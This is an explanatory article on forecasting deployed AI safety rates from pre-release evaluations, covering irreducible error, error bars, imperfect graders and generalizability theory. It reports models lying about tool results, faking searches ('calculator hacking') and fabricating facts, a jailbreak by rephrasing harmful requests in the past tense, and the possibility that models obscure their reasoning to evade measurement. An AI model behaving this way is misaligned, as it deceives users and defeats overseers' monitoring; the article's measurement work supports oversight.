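# Predicting deployed AI behaviour from safety evaluations, and the error that cannot be removed

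## What a safety score is meant to predict, and what irreducible error is

A safety evaluation is a test, run on chosen inputs, of how often an AI model does something unwanted or whether it can do something dangerous. AI developers run many such tests before they release a model, and companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They use the model's answers to test prompts to predict its deployed behaviour, meaning what the released model does with real users. This prediction will have some error. Better work could have removed part of it, and the rest is the irreducible error, which even the best possible predictor would have made with the same information.

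In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model behind ChatGPT, would misbehave in each of 20 ways. They based the forecasts on its replies to conversations that users had held with an earlier model. One of the 20 was "lying about tools", which meant misstating what a tool such as a web browser returned, or inventing a result and crediting it to a tool. They forecast 198.2 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate in production traffic, the real conversations of the released model, was 206.8. The previous model's rate had been 65.0, so they had predicted a threefold rise, and their forecast was within 5% of the observed rate.

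The same batch of forecasts held a bad miss. "Calculator hacking" is their name for a model using the browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and measured 35.2, an error of 21×. (Multiplicative error is the larger of forecast over outcome and outcome over forecast, so 2× means off by a factor of two either way.)

The figures above come from the team's second set of forecasts, registered on 20 April 2026, after the launch. The team had registered a first set on 6 March, before the launch, and then improved its method. The production outcomes already existed when the team registered the second set, but nobody on the team looked at them until 21 April.

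### Ranking, direction and rate

People put safety scores to three different uses, and a score can serve one of them while failing another.

Ranking means choosing the safest of several models. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) gives the example of a Norwegian public agency that must choose a language model to pilot for public-service guidance. The agency only needs the scores to be in the right order, so a test harsh enough to triple every candidate's failure rate would be fine, because it wouldn't change the ranking.

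At each new release, a developer faces the question of direction, which is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. This resembles ranking, except that the old and new models serve users at different times, so a change in what people ask can raise or lower the behaviour's rate regardless of how the models differ.

Predicting a rate is the most demanding use of a safety score. Anyone who wants to know how many incidents to expect, or whether a harm stays below a tolerable level, needs the rate itself.

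Disallowed sexual content in GPT-5.4 shows that an estimate can get the direction of a change right and the rate badly wrong, or the reverse. In production, the rate rose from 88.7 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 110.2 with GPT-5.4. On OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real user prompts that drew bad behaviour from past models, the unsafe share also rose, from 3.9% to 6.7%. But 6.7% is about 60 times the production rate, as one would expect from prompts chosen for being difficult. Williams and colleagues forecast a rate of 92.1 per 100,000, which was only 1.2× off. They still scored its direction as wrong, because they compared it with a simulated rate of 100.3 for GPT-5.2 and so predicted a fall. Compared with GPT-5.2's measured rate of 88.7, the same forecast would have predicted a rise. When the true change is as small as 1.2×, a forecaster can estimate the rate well and still get the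 direction wrong because of the baseline used.

### Splitting the error in two

Write $Y$ for the outcome, $X$ for everything the forecaster knows, and $f(X)$ for the forecast. The best forecast anyone can make from $X$, if squared error is the measure, is the average of $Y$ over all the cases that look the same as far as $X$ goes. That average is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. The mean squared error of any forecaster then splits exactly:

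$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

This follows from adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ inside the square on the left and expanding. The cross term is zero because, once $X$ is fixed, $f(X) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ is a constant and $Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ averages to zero.

The first term on the right is the irreducible part, the spread of outcomes among cases that the forecaster cannot tell apart. No choice of $f$ can lower it, because $f$ does not appear in it. The second term measures how far the forecaster falls short of the best use of $X$, and it can go to zero. For rates that range from 1 to 300 per 100,000, it often makes sense to let $Y$ be the logarithm of the rate, so that being off by a factor of 2 counts the same at either end of the range.

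An invented example shows how the first term depends on $X$. Suppose a behaviour's deployed rate depends only on whether users use tools heavily and whether the developer ships an old or a new system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation). With light tool use, the rate is 20 per 100,000 under the old prompt and 60 under the new one. With heavy tool use, it is 140 under the old prompt and 180 under the new one. All four cases are equally likely.

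| What the forecaster knows | Best forecast | Irreducible term | Typical miss (its square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the long-run average | 100 | 4,000 | 63 |
| How heavily users lean on tools | 40 or 160 | 400 | 20 |
| Tool use and the system prompt | the exact rate | 0 | 0 |

Knowing one more fact about the users, whether they use tools, cuts the irreducible error by nine tenths, from 4,000 to 400. Suppose a forecaster knows about tool use but always guesses 30 too high, at 70 or 190. The second term is then 30 squared, or 900, and the total error is 1,300. That is still less than a third of the 4,000 that a perfect forecaster would get without knowing about tool use, so information can matter more than skill.

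The zero in the last row holds only for the underlying rate. In practice, we measure a count in a finite sample, and that count would vary even if nothing else changed, because language models ordinarily pick their words partly at random. In a sample of 100,000 replies, this variation adds about 100 to every figure in the third column, so the typical miss in the last row becomes about 10 cases. Counting more replies makes the measured rate less noisy, but it does so by changing the outcome $Y$, while the information $X$ stays the same. A claim about irreducible error therefore has to specify both exactly.

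### The objection to a fixed floor

Yan and Rahal (2025) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that the line between reducible and irreducible error depends on the information available, though textbooks often present it as a fact of nature. They say that claims that people's life outcomes are "unpredictable" are "entirely conditional on information sets". An outcome that nobody can predict from this year's survey may be easy to predict from next decade's records. They reserve the word *aleatoric* for randomness that no information would ever remove. They call all other error *epistemic*, because it comes from lack of knowledge, and research can in principle eliminate it.

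They divide the epistemic part by where it arises, and each piece has a counterpart in safety testing.

- Some error comes from inputs that are incomplete or badly measured. Williams and colleagues had to leave out conversations with file attachments, for example, so whatever GPT-5.4 does with attached files could not inform their forecast.
- Some comes from mistakes in the past outcomes on which a forecaster builds. The same team at first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, and any projection from the wrong figure would have inherited the mistake.
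- The rest comes from using the wrong function to get from inputs to outcome. To turn Challenging Prompts scores into rates, the team fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales through three earlier models, and three points give little assurance that a line is the right shape.

Yan and Rahal also make the stronger claim that nobody can know how close current predictions are to the aleatoric limit, because nobody can know what data will become collectible. This is persuasive for human lives, since no one can run the same childhood twice to see how much the result varies. With a language model, an evaluator can send the same prompt a thousand times and observe the spread. But that spread is irreducible only relative to what the evaluator knows, because someone who also knew the random seed and could reproduce the computation exactly could predict the reply. The users of a deployed model are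 also as open-ended as any population that Yan and Rahal have in mind.

The equation above still holds despite this objection. For a stated $X$ and $Y$, the first term is a definite number, whether or not anyone has estimated it. The objection only rules out quoting that number without $X$. For example, "No test can predict this behaviour to better than 2×" is incomplete because it doesn't say what information the forecast uses. A complete claim would be that, given 100,000 conversations from the previous model's users, the new model's replies to them and a fixed grader (the person or model that labels each response as showing the behaviour or not), no forecast of next month's rate can do better than 2×. A critic can then dispute the claim, or get past the 2× limit by collecting information that isn't listed.

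### Ideal conditions

*Ideal conditions* are the best information set a tester could hope for, in which the test and the deployment share the same model, mix of users and prompts, tools and grader. Real forecasts don't fully meet any of these conditions.

The model may differ because developers adjust it after launch. Williams and colleagues mention system-prompt updates during the deployments they studied. The mix of users and prompts shifts with the seasons, world events and new applications. Tool outputs are difficult to reproduce because they depend on things outside the conversation, such as the state of a code repository or a live web page on a particular day. The grader is the easiest to hold constant. Williams and colleagues wrote a grading prompt for each behaviour, froze it, and applied it to both simulated and real replies.

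Chance still causes some error even when all four match. If a behaviour's true rate is 200 per 100,000 replies, two separate samples of 100,000 replies from the same deployment will typically differ by about 20 cases, so a forecast can miss by that much without any flaw in the method.

Researchers cannot have ideal conditions before a release, because users have not yet written their messages, but they can come close afterwards. Williams and colleagues took prefixes (conversations up to and including a user message) from GPT-5.4's deployment, had GPT-5.4 answer them again, and compared the rates with those in production. The model, prompts and grader were the same on both sides, so any gap larger than chance most likely came from the tools or the rest of the replay setup.

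### Reliability and validity

Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome can hide the grader's errors. If it misses half of all lies about tools in both, the two numbers agree and the forecast looks excellent, but the true rate is double the measured one.

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. *Reliability* is the share of variance in a measurement that would recur if the measurement were repeated. If models' scores on a test have a variance of 10, and 9 of that would recur on a second run, the reliability is 0.9. *Validity* is whether the test measures what we use it to judge. Low reliability in a score limits how well it can predict anything, and noise in the measured outcomes limits how accurate even a perfect predictor can appear. Researchers call this second limit a noise ceiling. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, just as a bathroom scale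 that always reads four kilos heavy is perfectly reliable but gives the wrong weight.

The category "fabricated facts" shows how a measure could lose validity without anyone noticing. Williams and colleagues count a case when the model presents something as true although its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, indicates that it is not. They warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent. The measured rate would then drop even if the model fabricated just as often. Repeated runs would still give similar results, and the forecast might closely match the measured outcome, but both would underestimate fabrication.

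*When No Benchmark Exists* proposes a series of checks for comparing models in a language or sector that has no labelled safety test, so that a difference between two scores can count as evidence at all. It states plainly that passing the checks does not prove that a score reflects real-world safety in Norwegian public services, which the team deploying the model has to establish.

### The evaluation gap

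Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" when discussing whether existing tests manage that step. They write that performance on pre-deployment tests "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Much of their evidence concerns usefulness, and the evidence on safety is more limited. For instance, they cite a coding agent whose programs ran correctly but needed considerable human repair before they could be used in a real project.

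Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) use a multiple-choice format that lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. This is a failure of validity, and running the test again would not expose it. A fixed list of prompts can also easily leave out wordings that get past models' safety training. Researchers got past it simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

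In the most direct comparison, developers tuned models to sound warm or empathetic. According to Bengio and colleagues, these models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. If $X$ is the benchmark score, models with the same $X$ behave very differently, and the irreducible term is large. The result does not require Bengio and colleagues' inference that some harms surface only during deployment. Somebody measured the extra errors, so a test for them could presumably have found them before release, and adding its result to $X$ would lower the irreducible term.

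They also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 of what they call "real interactions". This shows that a model with a high score can still do harm. We can't tell how far off the prediction was, because Bengio and colleagues report neither the rate of unsafe responses nor any forecast of that rate based on the benchmarks.

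## How uncertain a single score is

Suppose a tester gives a model 500 prompts and the grader marks 25 of the replies as failures, for a score of 5%. If a second tester repeats the test with 500 new prompts, the score will probably be slightly different, perhaps 4.2% or 6%. This is partly because the prompts are different. The model also picks its words partly at random, so it might have answered even the original prompts differently the second time. And the grader may have mislabelled some replies in either test.

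Statisticians have long known how to measure the noise from prompts and answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is an early account of how to do this for language models. Grader error needs separate treatment because much of it does not average out.

### Prompts and answers

Miller treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. Each prompt has its own probability of making the model fail. Write $\sigma_P^2$ for the variance of that probability from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma_A^2$ for the average variance among repeated answers to the same prompt. With $n$ prompts and $k$ answers to each, the variance of the overall score is

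$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_P^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{k}\right)$$

Its square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and the failure rate over the whole supply of prompts. Raising $k$ shrinks only the answer noise, while raising $n$ shrinks the prompt noise too. Neither removes a mistake that the grader makes every time, which shifts the score by the same amount in a small test and a huge one. (If a grader labels the same reply differently on different days, that inconsistency adds to $\sigma_A^2$ and shrinks along with it.)

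When each prompt gets one answer, scored pass or fail, the two terms always add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the failure rate, so the tester doesn't need to know them separately. At a 5% failure rate, the sum is 0.0475. Dividing by the 500 prompts and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0097, or about 1 percentage point. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 3.1% to 6.9%.

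Whether it helps to ask each prompt ten times depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. Here are the standard errors, in percentage points, for three invented models that all fail 5% of the time:

| Where the failures come from | 500 prompts, 1 answer each | 500 prompts, 10 answers each | 5,000 prompts, 1 answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 5% of the time | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
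| One prompt in ten fails half the time, the rest never | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| One prompt in twenty always fails, the rest never | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

The last two columns both use 5,000 answers. Adding new prompts is always at least as good as collecting more answers to existing ones, but someone has to write the prompts, while extra answers take only computing time. In Miller's example, where the prompts' failure rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, collecting two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third. Four answers cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

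Miller warns against two shortcuts. One is treating 5,000 answers to 500 prompts as 5,000 independent observations, which makes the standard error too small. The other is lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is. At zero temperature, a model that used to answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time answers it correctly every time. The answer noise disappears, but in Miller's example the prompt noise triples, and resampling answers can't reduce it. The test also no longer matches what users will see, unless the developer deploys the model at that temperature.

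### Prompts that resemble each other

The formula assumes that the prompts are unrelated, but safety prompts often aren't. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that builds standard tests for AI. MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of a single seed. A model that fails on one variant will probably fail on others, so ten variants provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

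The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. Write $d_i$ for the score on prompt $i$ minus the average score. Miller adds a term for every pair of prompts in the same cluster, which comes to this if each pair is counted once:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs in the same cluster}} d_i\,d_j$$

If prompts in a cluster tend to fail together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With equal clusters of $m$ prompts and a correlation of $\rho$ within each, the variance grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. Suppose the 500 prompts were ten versions each of 50 seed prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 within each cluster. The factor is then 5.5, the standard error rises from 1 point to 2.3, and the test is only about as precise as one with 90 unrelated prompts.

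Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks. DROP is a reading test with many questions about each passage, and the adjustment raised its standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. MGSM asks the same maths questions in several languages, and its standard error nearly doubled.

Real conversations can be clustered too. Williams and colleagues calculated error bars for the misbehaviour rates they measured using the simple formula, which treats every reply as independent. If the sample includes several replies to the same user, and those replies tend to go wrong together, the error bars are too narrow.

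### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Developers usually test a new model and its predecessor on the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old model fails on 25 of 500 prompts and the new one on 35, a gap of 2 percentage points. If the developer treats the scores as two separate experiments, the gap has a standard error of 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance.

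The two models can also be compared prompt by prompt. If both failed on the same 20 prompts, the old model failed alone on 5 and the new model failed alone on 15. The shared failures cancel out, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, and the gap is more than two standard errors from zero.

The variance of the difference between scores $A$ and $B$ is $\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$, so pairing helps whenever the same prompts are difficult for both models. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and asks developers to publish the paired standard errors and the correlation, because a reader who has only the two totals can't calculate them. Production rates can't be paired, because the old and new models answer different users.

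### How many prompts a test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Let $\delta$ be the smallest difference worth detecting and $V$ the variance of the difference on a single prompt. The number of prompts needed is

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\frac{V}{\delta^2}$$

where the $z$ terms set the two risks of error. With the common choices of a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the squared bracket is about 7.85. Miller works an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

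To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% in one model to 7% in another, a tester needs about 2,200 prompts for each model, or about 1,100 if both models answer the same prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. With only 500 prompts for each model, and a different set for each, the rate would have to nearly double, to 9.6%, for the test to have the same chance of detecting the rise.

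Deployed misbehaviour is rarer still. To detect a doubling from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000, a developer needs about 235,000 replies from each model, even with a perfect grader. (When a test finds no failures at all, the estimated standard error is zero, which is plainly wrong, so testers need other methods.)

### What developers report

Miller wrote in 2024 that error bars were "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer evaluations. The Llama 3 technical report was an exception, but its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because they did not account for clustering.

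Later work gives little sign of a general change. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that evaluations graded by a language model typically come without an interval. Fiedler (2026) also calls this common practice in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. *When No Benchmark Exists* cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks in which minimal statistical testing was the norm. None of these sources shows what share of developers report intervals, because the first two make general remarks and the review covers benchmarks rather than developers' release reports.

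For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues audited about 100,000 public results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, developers had filled in none of these settings and outside parties had filled in 16.6% of them. A reader who knows the score and the number of prompts can still quickly calculate a basic standard error, but clustered and paired standard errors require the score on each prompt.

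Williams and colleagues did better than this by reporting error bars and preregistering their statistical tests. But error bars of this kind assume that the grader's labels are correct, and Lee and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the grader is a language model.

### When the grader is wrong

Two numbers describe how well a grader sorts failures from acceptable replies. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of real failures that it flags, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves unflagged. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the measured rate is

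$$p = \mathrm{Se}\cdot\theta + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\theta)$$

The first term counts the failures that the grader catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader seems very good, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and only one false alarm per 1,000 acceptable replies. It catches 9 of the 10 real cases but also flags about 100 of the 99,990 acceptable replies. Fewer than one in ten flagged replies is a real case, and the measured rate is about 109 per 100,000, nearly 11 times the true rate.

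Suppose a new model doubles the true rate to 20. The grader catches 18 cases and still raises about 100 false alarms, so the measured rate rises only to about 118. To detect this 8% rise with the usual 80% power, a developer would need about 2.2 million replies from each model, roughly nine times as many as with a perfect grader.

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which dates from 1978 and corrects estimates of how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect:

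$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

In the example, this is 0.00009 divided by 0.899, which recovers the true rate of 10 per 100,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) set out the same estimator for language-model graders. The estimator only works if the grader is more likely to flag a real failure than an acceptable reply.

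### Why the correction is fragile

The numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, the measured rate and the false-alarm rate, so a small error in either can exceed the difference itself. If the tester knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly and has 100,000 replies, the corrected estimate of 10 per 100,000 has a standard error of about 12. With a perfect grader, the standard error would be about 3.

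In practice, the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of replies that people have labelled as well. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate. With $m_0$ acceptable replies and $m_1$ real failures in the calibration set, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}$$

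For a rare behaviour, $\theta^2$ is tiny, so the last term in the numerator hardly matters, but the middle term has a large effect. If the tester believes the false-alarm rate is 1.1 per 1,000 when it is really 1.0, the corrected estimate falls below zero.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies a correction and sets the result to zero in such cases. Its grader sorted pairs of items from scientific reviews into similar and not similar, and wrongly labelled 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set as similar. A calibration set of that size is adequate when the measured rate is well above 3%. It is too small to measure a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, because 94 acceptable replies would most likely produce no false alarms.

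People would have to label about half a million acceptable replies to reduce the standard error from the false-alarm term alone to 5 per 100,000. With that many human labels, the tester could ignore the grader and count failures directly, which would give a standard error of about 1.4 per 100,000. Lee and colleagues find more generally that a corrected grader has the best chance of beating human labels alone when the true rate is near one half. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

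The correction works much better for common outcomes. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. However, the simulated rates were 5 percentage points apart, which is far too coarse to test outcomes measured in cases per 100,000.

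When a behaviour is rare, people have much less work to do if they reread only the replies that the grader flags. In the example, they would read 109 of the 100,000 replies and find 9 of the 10 real cases. To find out how many cases the grader missed, they would have to search the unflagged replies, where only about one in 100,000 is a real case.

### Reusing a calibration

Real failures are rare, so testers usually have to add extra ones to the calibration set to measure the grader's sensitivity. The Rogan–Gladen estimator still works with these additions, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration set as on the test. Lee and colleagues show that some other corrections do not. One of them adds the average gap between human and grader labels in the calibration set to the raw score, and it becomes biased when the failure rate differs between the calibration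 set and the test.

Even so, constant sensitivity and specificity is a strong assumption. Failures that a tester collects on purpose may be more blatant than those in ordinary use, and a grader who can't see the model's reasoning may miss more of them.

The grader's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the reply. Fiedler measures accuracy with Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. In one test, Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions by two smaller models. Its $J$ was 0.38 on the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler used a single calibration for both models, one of the corrected comparisons in biology indicated with high confidence that the wrong model was more accurate. In simulations with a poor grader and a large enough difference in $J$, correcting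 the scores with a shared calibration gave worse results than leaving them uncorrected.

Developers run this risk whenever they validate a grader on one model's replies and then use it on the next model. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before trusting a shared correction. For rare behaviours, a high $J$ doesn't guarantee an accurate raw measurement. The grader in the worked example has a $J$ of 0.899, but its raw measurement is wrong by a factor of 11.

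### How a forecast and an outcome can both be wrong

Suppose a developer forecasts that the true rate of a behaviour will stay at 10 per 100,000, but it doubles to 20 after release. The forecast is off by a factor of 2. If the same grader labelled the data for both the forecast and the outcome, however, the developer might see a forecast of 109 and an outcome of 118, an error of only 1.08×. The grader's false alarms add to both numbers and bring their ratio closer to 1, so a grader with more false alarms can make a forecast look more accurate.

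The rates that Williams and colleagues published put some limit on this problem, because a grader can't raise more false alarms than flags. They measured disallowed self-harm content at 3.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-alarm rate was below about 4 per 100,000, far better than the one in 1,000 assumed above. For "lying about tools", the measured rate of 206.8 per 100,000 doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, which would account for nearly half the cases. A low measured rate doesn't limit missed failures in the same way, since a grader that misses most of them also produces a low rate.

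Williams and colleagues say that their graders "have been validated but may be imperfect". Their comparison tests whether they can predict the graders' output. Checking whether that output is correct requires people to label a sample of the replies independently.

### Grader error in AILuminate

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, has 12,000 confidential test prompts across 12 kinds of hazard, and several language models together grade each reply as a violation or not. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the uncertainty in its scores to the sample of prompts, the randomness of the replies and the grader's errors. From what they have observed, grader error is the largest source.

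This is plausible given the size of the test. At a violation rate of 5%, 12,000 unrelated prompts give a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points from prompts and answers together. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of replies would shift the score by several times as much. But Ghosh and colleagues calculated bounds only for grader error, so they did not fully measure the ranking. They say they concentrated on grader error because they expected it to be large. The human labels they used as correct when training the grader are also uncertain. Each was the majority vote of three raters, and they want clearer instructions and more raters per reply.

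The benchmark's grader is designed to miss as few violations as possible, which leads to many false alarms, so the scores probably overstate how often models misbehave. The resulting error band can span several of the five grades. The top grade, Excellent, requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, or 12 flagged replies out of 12,000. A grader that raises one false alarm per 1,000 replies would reach that limit even if the model never misbehaved.

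The other grades depend on the model's violation rate divided by that of a reference system. Ghosh and colleagues are only partly right that the grader's errors have much less effect on the grade because they inflate both rates. Adding the same amount to both rates barely changes their difference but pulls their ratio towards 1. Suppose a model truly breaks the rules 2% of the time and the reference system 1%. The true ratio is 2, which earns a Fair. If the grader catches every violation but also flags 2% of acceptable replies, the measured rates are 3.96% and 2.98%. Their ratio is 1.3, which earns a Good.

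### Comparing models without labels

Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires correct labels, which nobody has made for many languages and sectors. *When No Benchmark Exists* replaces the labels with three checks and tests them on SimpleAudit, its authors' own scoring tool. In SimpleAudit, one language model (the auditor) plays the user, the model under test replies, and a third model grades the conversation. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a safer model.

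They first checked that the tool responds to a safety difference they had created. They compared ordinary models with "abliterated" copies, which are similarly capable but have had their tendency to refuse requests removed. They measured the difference with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scores higher than one of the altered model. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. With the larger auditors and graders, the AUROC was at least 0.89 for every model size tested.

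Next, they swapped the tested model, the auditor and the grader in turn, and measured how much of the variance in scores each explained after accounting for the other two. The tested model explained 0.52, the auditor 0.28 and the grader 0.25. These are partial shares, so they needn't add up to 1. The figures leave out noise from the choice of prompts because all the tests used the same eight Norwegian scenarios.

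The grader ranks last among the sources of uncertainty here and first in AILuminate, but the two studies measured different things. Ghosh and colleagues measured how far the grader's labels are from human ones. *When No Benchmark Exists* measures how much the score changes when the grader is replaced, which would not reveal a mistake that all the graders share. It also argues that much of the disagreement between graders is about the overall level of the scores, and that this part largely cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Differences between auditors don't cancel in the same way.

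Some graders were still unfit for use. Of the failures that a GPT-5 grader rated as serious, the smallest grader rated 44% as minor or as no failure. The two larger local graders did this about 10% of the time, and the GPT-5 grader disagreed with itself in this way 4% of the time.

Finally, they checked whether scores stabilise over repeated runs. For the safe models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs, and an average of nine runs was within 0.9. They conclude that ten runs make scores stable to within about one point. But the nine runs were among the ten, so the two averages were bound to be close. If runs are independent and roughly normally distributed, a typical deviation of 8.3 points implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for an average of ten runs, and about 5 points for the difference between two models. Their advice to the Norwegian agency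 is based on gaps of 5 to 20 points, so ten runs are enough to detect the larger gaps but not the smallest.

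## How much a score depends on the test that produced it

A single published safety score depends partly on the model and partly on the benchmark and prompt format. A standard error calculated within one test covers only the noise from prompts and answers. Running the same eight scenarios ten times, for example, can make a model's average score more stable, but it can't show whether models would rank in the same order on eight different scenarios or on another benchmark.

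*Generalizability theory* divides the spread in a set of scores among the sources of that spread. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced it in 1963 to work out how much a measurement would differ under other conditions.

### Splitting scores by source

Suppose a tester gives every model every benchmark in every prompt format, and repeats each combination several times. This is a *crossed* design. It lets the tester write each score as a sum of effects, for model $m$, benchmark $b$, format $f$ and repetition $r$:

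$$X_{mbfr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_b + \gamma_f + (\alpha\beta)_{mb} + (\alpha\gamma)_{mf} + (\beta\gamma)_{bf} + (\alpha\beta\gamma)_{mbf} + \varepsilon_{mbfr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far a model is generally above or below it, and $\beta_b$ and $\gamma_f$ are how easy the benchmark and the format are for all models. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, $(\alpha\beta)_{mb}$ is how much better or worse a model does on one benchmark than you would expect from its general level and the benchmark's difficulty. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the part of the score that changes when the tester repeats the same test on the same model. The variance of each term is its *variance component*.

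It is essential to test the same models on the same benchmarks. If every developer tested its own model on its own benchmark, nobody could tell whether a good score came from a safe model or an easy benchmark.

For ranking models, a benchmark's difficulty doesn't matter, because it moves all the scores together. Interactions that involve the model do matter, because they change the order. With a single format, $n_b$ benchmarks and $n_r$ runs of each, the share of the variance in the models' average scores that belongs to the models themselves is the *generalizability coefficient*:

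$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mb}}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n_b\,n_r}}$$

In an invented case, the model variance is 4, the model-by-benchmark variance is 12 and the residual variance is 8. If the tester runs four benchmarks once each, the models' averages have a variance of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Differences between the models account for 4 of that 9, so $G$ is 0.44. With sixteen benchmarks, $G$ is 0.76.

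| Benchmarks | $G$ with 1 run of each | $G$ with 10 runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Running sixteen benchmarks once gives a $G$ of 0.76 with 16 runs, compared with 0.56 from running four benchmarks ten times, which takes 40 runs. With only four benchmarks, no number of repetitions could raise $G$ above 0.57.

The tester has to estimate the components from the scores. Variation between repeated runs of the same model on the same benchmark gives the residual variance. If the gaps between models change across benchmarks by more than this variation can explain, the excess gives the interaction. The tester then subtracts both kinds of noise from the variance of the models' average scores, which leaves the model variance.

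With few models, this subtraction can easily give a negative number, which is impossible for a variance. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the usual convention of setting such estimates to zero. A reported zero therefore often means the design couldn't separate differences between models from noise, and the models may still differ.

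When the aim is to predict a rate, variation in difficulty between benchmarks also counts as error. If that variance were 36 in the invented case, using four benchmarks would add 9 (36 ÷ 4) to the denominator, and the coefficient would fall from 0.44 to 0.22. Statisticians call this stricter coefficient the *index of dependability*.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, by convention, a coefficient of 0.80 is adequate for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for decisions about groups. But a coefficient covers only the conditions the tester varied. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), some language models grading essays reached 0.90 to 1.00 from a single run, yet on three of four essay sets even the best grader was further from the human scores than two trained human raters were from each other.

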